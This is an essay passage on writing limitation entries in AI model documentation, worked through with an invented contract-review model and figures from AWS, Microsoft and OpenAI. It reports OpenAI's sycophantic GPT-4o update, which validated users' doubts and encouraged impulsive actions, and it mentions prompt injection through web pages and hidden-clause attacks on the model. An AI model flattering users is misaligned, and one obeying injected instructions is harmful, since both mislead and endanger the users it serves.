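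The more serious worry is that disclosure could help attackers. California lets developers redact information to protect cybersecurity, public safety or national security, which is sensible for a test report that explains how to get past a model's safeguards. Disclosing ordinary limitations can also help people who want to defeat a system. For example, a school needs to know if its exam-monitoring software misses phones held below the desk, but students could use the same information to cheat.

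A student falsely accused of cheating needs to know how often the software raises false alarms. Publishing that rate would help cheats very little. Police could likewise disclose how often a face search returns innocent people without revealing which disguises work. The EU database doesn't separate error rates from details that help people evade detection. It will include the full instructions for exam-monitoring software and none for the face-search systems that police use.

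## How to write a limitation that a user can act on

A developer can fill in every field on the EU's form for general-purpose models and still leave customers unsure what to do. *Amazon Nova 2 Lite*, AWS's service card for one of Amazon's language models, warns that the model "may produce inaccurate or inappropriate content". Like other disclaimers, this warning doesn't help a customer decide which answers to check.

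Contract review is a good example for writing a better limitation, because companies already promote language models for it. Microsoft suggests analysing contracts as a use for the reasoning models it sells through Azure, its cloud service, and AWS advertises that Nova 2 Lite accepts documents of up to 400 pages. Suppose a company sells a model called Contract Reader 4.1, which lists every clause that lets either side end a contract early. The company, the model and all the figures about them are invented.

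### From a vague warning to a full entry

The company's first draft is "Contract Reader may produce inaccurate information". Its testers have noticed that the model sometimes leaves a termination clause off its list when a contract is over 100 pages. Adding the failure and the condition gives "may miss a termination clause in contracts over 100 pages". This is already much better, since a lawyer can check the page count before running the model.

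But "may" could mean one contract in three or one in ten thousand. The company therefore collects 1,000 English-language leases and supply contracts of over 100 pages, pays lawyers to mark every termination clause, and compares their marks with the model's lists. The model missed one clause in each of 40 contracts, a rate of 4%. The entry should describe this test as well as the rate, so that a bank with scanned loan agreements can see that its documents differ from those tested. A comparison with shorter contracts is also useful, since the model missed a clause in only three of 1,000.

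Lawyers also need to know whether they would notice the error. Here they wouldn't, because long contracts often have several termination clauses, and a list of three looks as complete as a list of four. If the software crashed on 4% of contracts instead, users would hardly need a warning, because they would see each failure.

The entry then has to tell users what to do. "Review all output carefully" would mean reading the whole contract, which is the work they bought the model to avoid. The company tries a shorter check that takes six minutes. Lawyers search the contract for "terminat", "cancel" and "expir" and compare the results with the model's list. Lawyers who don't know where the errors are try this on the 40 contracts, mixed in with others, and find 30 of the missing clauses. The other ten contain none of the search terms. The entry should include this, because users might otherwise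 assume that the check makes the list complete.

Here is the version for deployers:

> In contracts over 100 pages, Contract Reader 4.1 can leave a termination clause off its list, and the list will still look complete. It missed one clause in each of 40 contracts, out of 1,000 English-language leases and supply contracts of that length, compared with 3 of 1,000 shorter contracts. You can check the list by searching the contract for "terminat", "cancel" and "expir" and comparing the results. This takes about six minutes and found 30 of the 40 missing clauses. The search won't find clauses that use other words. We tested the default settings in October 2026 and have not tested scanned contracts or other languages.

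*The CLeAR Documentation Framework for AI Transparency* (Chmielinski, Newman et al., 2024) calls documentation "actionable" if it has the right level of detail for its intended readers to make informed decisions. So few entries meet that standard probably because they are hard to write. The paper reports that Hugging Face's internal research found the sections on bias, risks and limitations to be the most useful parts of a model card, but also the hardest and slowest to write. For example, Contract Reader's entry is only about 100 words long, but lawyers had to mark 2,000 contracts to produce it.

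### Whether the check is worth the time

A firm that reviews 500 long contracts a month can expect the model to miss about 20 clauses. This estimate comes from a test sample, and the long-run monthly average is probably between 15 and 27. Checking all 500 contracts takes 50 hours and should catch 15 of the 20 missed clauses, leaving five.

Catching each clause therefore takes three hours and 20 minutes. If a lawyer's time costs $150 an hour, the check is worthwhile when a missed clause costs the firm more than $500 on average. Suppose the firm also reviews 2,000 shorter contracts a month. The model will miss about six clauses in them, and checking every contract would take 200 hours and catch four or five of those clauses, at a cost of nearly $6,700 each. A firm that had read only the vague warning would have no reason to treat long and short contracts differently.

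The firm must also decide whether to use the model at all, which depends on how its lawyers would do without it. Suppose they need two hours to review a long contract without the model, or 30 minutes with it plus six minutes for the check. The model then saves 700 hours a month. If lawyers working alone would miss ten clauses a month, using the model with the check is both quicker and safer. If they would miss only two, the firm has to weigh the 700 hours saved against three more missed clauses, and it may reasonably use the model for office leases but not for the purchase of a company.

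### The same entry for users and in the product

A lawyer in the middle of a review needs much less text. This message would appear beside the model's list, and only for long contracts:

> This contract has 142 pages. For contracts this long, about 1 list in 25 is missing a termination clause. Search for "terminat", "cancel" and "expir" before you rely on this list.

The message leaves out the test method and the version, which the lawyer can find through a link. It includes the action because, in one of the experiments on warnings, people who learned that an AI was probably wrong may not have known what to do next. Lawyers won't see the message on short contracts, so they have less reason to start ignoring it.

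The company can also build the check into the product. For any contract over 100 pages, the software would run the search itself and show the results that aren't on the model's list. The lawyer would have to mark whether each result is a termination clause before exporting the list. The check would be on by default, but a deployer could turn it off, for example to sort an archive of expired contracts. Amazon, by contrast, advised police to use a 99% threshold for face matching but left the default at 80%.

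The message would still be necessary with the setting, because the automatic search would also miss clauses with unusual wording. If lawyers read the results properly, about 1 list in 100 would still be missing a clause, and the message should be changed to give that figure. The true figure may be higher, because some lawyers will click through the results without reading them.

Microsoft (2026) describes two similar defaults in its consumer assistant, Copilot. Its Cowork feature, which can send emails and manage files, asks the user to approve sensitive actions before taking them. Teenagers automatically get additional protections in some chats.

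### Published designs

Letting readers try a model on their own examples can make its model card more useful. In *Interactive Model Cards*, Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues (2022) showed a standard card to ten experts in fields such as machine learning and AI ethics. All ten doubted that an analyst without such training would understand it or know how to act on it. The team then built an interactive card for a model that classifies sentences as positive or negative. Readers could type in sentences, upload data and see how well the model did on sentences about particular groups of people, with a warning when there were too few examples.

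Researchers tested an interactive model card on 20 analysts without formal training in machine learning, and 18 found it easier to read and understand than the standard card. Four said that its text, visuals and interactive options led to information overload. The study recorded the analysts' opinions but didn't measure whether they made better decisions. The researchers demonstrated the interactive card to the analysts, which may have made those opinions more favorable.

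Trying a model can mislead users when failures are rare. A lawyer who ran 20 long contracts through Contract Reader would have a 44% chance of seeing no missed clause. An interactive card could show the lawyer what a missed clause looks like, but the developer's larger test gives a much better estimate of how often the model misses one.

Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard rightly requires teams to give customers evidence that a system is fit for each intended use. For services that other companies build on, this evidence belongs in a Transparency Note, Microsoft's equivalent of a model card. But the Microsoft note that suggests analysing contracts gives no test results for that use and only refers readers to OpenAI's system cards for more detail. For models that accept very long inputs, the note advises customers to test their applications thoroughly but doesn't describe what tends to go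 wrong.

One caution in that note is much closer to a full entry because it includes the version, the failures and an action. Microsoft warns that GPT-5.4 is more likely than earlier versions to produce explicit content, and harmful content when summarising. It recommends that customers evaluate their content filter settings before launch and monitor the product afterwards. Failure rates for GPT-5.4 and its predecessor would help customers decide how strict to make the filters.

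Microsoft gives users of its office software less help. Its card for Microsoft 365 Copilot, which replaced a Transparency Note in February 2026, lists dependence on an internet connection as a limitation. For more on the known limitations of AI-generated content, the card refers readers to the Azure note and an Anthropic system card. An office worker whose contract summary left something out would have to search two long documents about the underlying models.

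AWS (2024) presents its service cards as a single place to find a service's intended uses, limitations and advice on performance. The Nova 2 Lite card has some of the parts of a good entry, including a clear condition and an action to take when it applies. AWS dates the card to a particular release and explains that the model supports over 200 languages but that its safeguards are intended for only 15. Customers who use other languages should check the output carefully.

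The card also includes some rates, mostly for harmful content. For example, the model gave safe responses to over 98% of about 6,400 prompts designed to produce harmful ones. On general knowledge, AWS reports only that its models "perform well, given the intrinsic limitations" of the technology. A law firm would learn far more from the card about the risk of offensive output than about the risk of factual errors.

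Partnership on AI, a coalition that works with companies, academics and civil society groups, publishes *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*. Developers enter their model type and release plan on the website and get a list of minimum and recommended practices. For narrow-purpose models with open weights, the minimum practices include publishing limitations and giving users a way to send feedback. Giving other developers documentation of the limitations and of ways to reduce the risks is only recommended, although those developers are often in the best position to act.

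### Limitations nobody has found

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model validated users' doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), results from the company's standard tests and a small user trial had looked good, but its launch checks didn't include a test for sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway and began withdrawing it within days.

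A developer can publish the gaps in its testing, even though it can't describe failures it hasn't found. Chmielinski and colleagues recommend stating knowledge gaps and uncertainties openly. For example, OpenAI could have written that it had not measured sycophancy and that some testers had noticed a change. The sentence about scanned contracts in Contract Reader's entry has the same purpose.

Good results also need to be reported with the number of cases tested. If the company tested 100 scanned contracts and found no missed clauses, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%, or 15 missed clauses in every 500 contracts. "No errors in 100 contracts" is much more informative than "no known errors".

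Users will find some of the remaining failures, so every entry should include a way to report them. But few users will notice a missing clause, so the company would also have to keep paying lawyers to check a random sample of contracts.

### Entries that a model update makes wrong

After the sycophancy episode, OpenAI promised that its announcements of incremental updates to ChatGPT would explain known limitations. Its *Model Release Notes* suggest that it has done so unevenly. For a voice update in June 2025, OpenAI disclosed variations in tone and rare "unintended sounds resembling ads, gibberish, or background music". Its notes on five updates to its Instant models between January and May 2026 list no limitations.

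A model can also change while keeping its name. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI reduced how long GPT-5.2 Thinking worked on a problem at two of its settings, and accidentally did the same at a third, called Extended. Until OpenAI restored Extended on 4 February, customers who had chosen it for difficult work got less thinking time than before. An entry based on tests from December might have been wrong even though it named the right model.

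An entry should therefore specify the settings as well as the version, and the developer should rerun the test whenever either changes. The developer should also keep the test contracts out of the training data, or the model may do well on them only because it was trained on them. AWS promises to notify customers of new versions of Nova 2 Lite and give them time to switch, and it advises them to retest the model on their own uses.

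An outdated entry can lead users to waste money even when the new model is better. Suppose Contract Reader 4.2 misses clauses in only 20 of the 1,000 test contracts, and the six-minute check still catches three in four. The firm would now spend 50 hours a month to catch seven or eight clauses, at about $1,000 each, and some firms could sensibly stop checking. If the company hasn't rerun the test yet, it should keep the old figures and state that they apply to version 4.1.

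### Open-ended uses

Contract Reader has one use, but people might give a general assistant a lease, a medical record and a building tender in one afternoon. Microsoft advises companies that build on its Azure models to avoid "open-ended, unconstrained content generation", because this kind of use is more likely to produce offensive or harmful text. The advice is sensible for a company that can narrow its product, but people use assistants such as Copilot because they can ask them almost anything.

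AWS leaves much of the measurement to its customers. It tells them to define a good answer for their own use, have several people judge each output and calculate the share that passes. This is reasonable because two apps that summarise meetings with the same model will probably make different mistakes if one works from an automatic transcript and the other from typed notes. The method suits companies, but someone using a model to read a single lease can't run such a test.

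Developers can help users by describing failures by task and type of input instead of by profession. For example, "may miss items when listing everything of one kind in a document over 100 pages" could apply to termination clauses, allergies in a medical record or conditions in a tender. The developer would need to test several kinds of document before making such a broad statement. The assistant could then show the warning whenever someone uploaded a long document and asked for a complete list.

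In August 2026, OpenAI added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" to its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. This could lead models to state caveats in the conversations where they matter. However, a model that misses a clause usually does not detect the error, so the developer would have to give it the results of its tests, for example in its standing instructions.

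### Details that would help attackers

A seller who writes the contract could read Contract Reader's entry, pad the contract to more than 100 pages, and describe termination in unusual words. The company should still publish the entry, because buyers' lawyers need it to know when to check, and they can read a suspicious contract in full.

Suppose, though, that testers discover a phrase that makes the model skip the next clause almost every time. The company should warn users without revealing the phrase: "Someone who drafts a contract can hide a clause from the model. If you don't trust the other side, read the termination provisions yourself." It should also explain that the 4% rate comes from ordinary contracts and doesn't apply to ones written to deceive the model. The company can publish the phrase once it has fixed the weakness.

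Chmielinski and colleagues would let developers limit the release of information that could lead to security breaches, misuse or fraud. Partnership on AI similarly recommends being open about safeguards "while protecting integrity". Microsoft does this well when it warns that malicious instructions on a web page can make a model that operates a computer run commands the user didn't intend. It recommends using a virtual machine (an isolated, simulated computer) with no access to sensitive data. Customers can follow this advice without seeing a working attack.

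Companies could abuse this exception to hide embarrassing weaknesses, so they should withhold only details that would help an attacker much more than a user. The company should disclose in the entry that it has withheld something, as in California's transparency reports, and state when it will reconsider.

### Testing whether an entry changes behaviour

Chmielinski and colleagues argue that developers should evaluate whether documentation helps its readers meet their goals. Contract Reader's developer could do this at firms that agree to take part, by randomly assigning half of their lawyers to see the specific message and the other half to see "may produce inaccurate information". It should randomize by lawyer rather than by contract, because a lawyer who has seen the specific message may remember it when reviewing the next contract.

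Suppose the firms review 3,000 long contracts in six months, divided equally between the two groups. The model would miss about 60 clauses in each group's contracts. If lawyers given the vague message never ran the search, they would find none of the 60. If lawyers given the specific message ran it half the time, they would find about 22, and if they always ran it, they would find 45.

To count the clauses that nobody found, independent lawyers would have to read all 3,000 contracts, which would take 6,000 hours at two hours each. Planting errors would take less work. With the firms' consent, the software could remove a clause from some of the model's correct lists, record whether the lawyer found it, and restore it before any advice reached a client. But clauses that the model found may also be easier for people to find, so the planted errors could make the lawyers' check look more effective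 than it is.

The company should also measure the message's drawbacks. It could record how long reviews take, whether lawyers start searching short contracts unnecessarily, and whether they add clauses unrelated to termination to the list. Comparing the first month with the sixth would show whether lawyers had begun to ignore the message, which the experiments on warnings could not show because each lasted only one session.

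A third group could use the version with the built-in search. If the search worked better than the vague message but the specific message did not, the company should turn the search on for everyone. If neither worked, it should tell firms not to rely on the model for contracts over 100 pages, and set the software to refuse such contracts by default.
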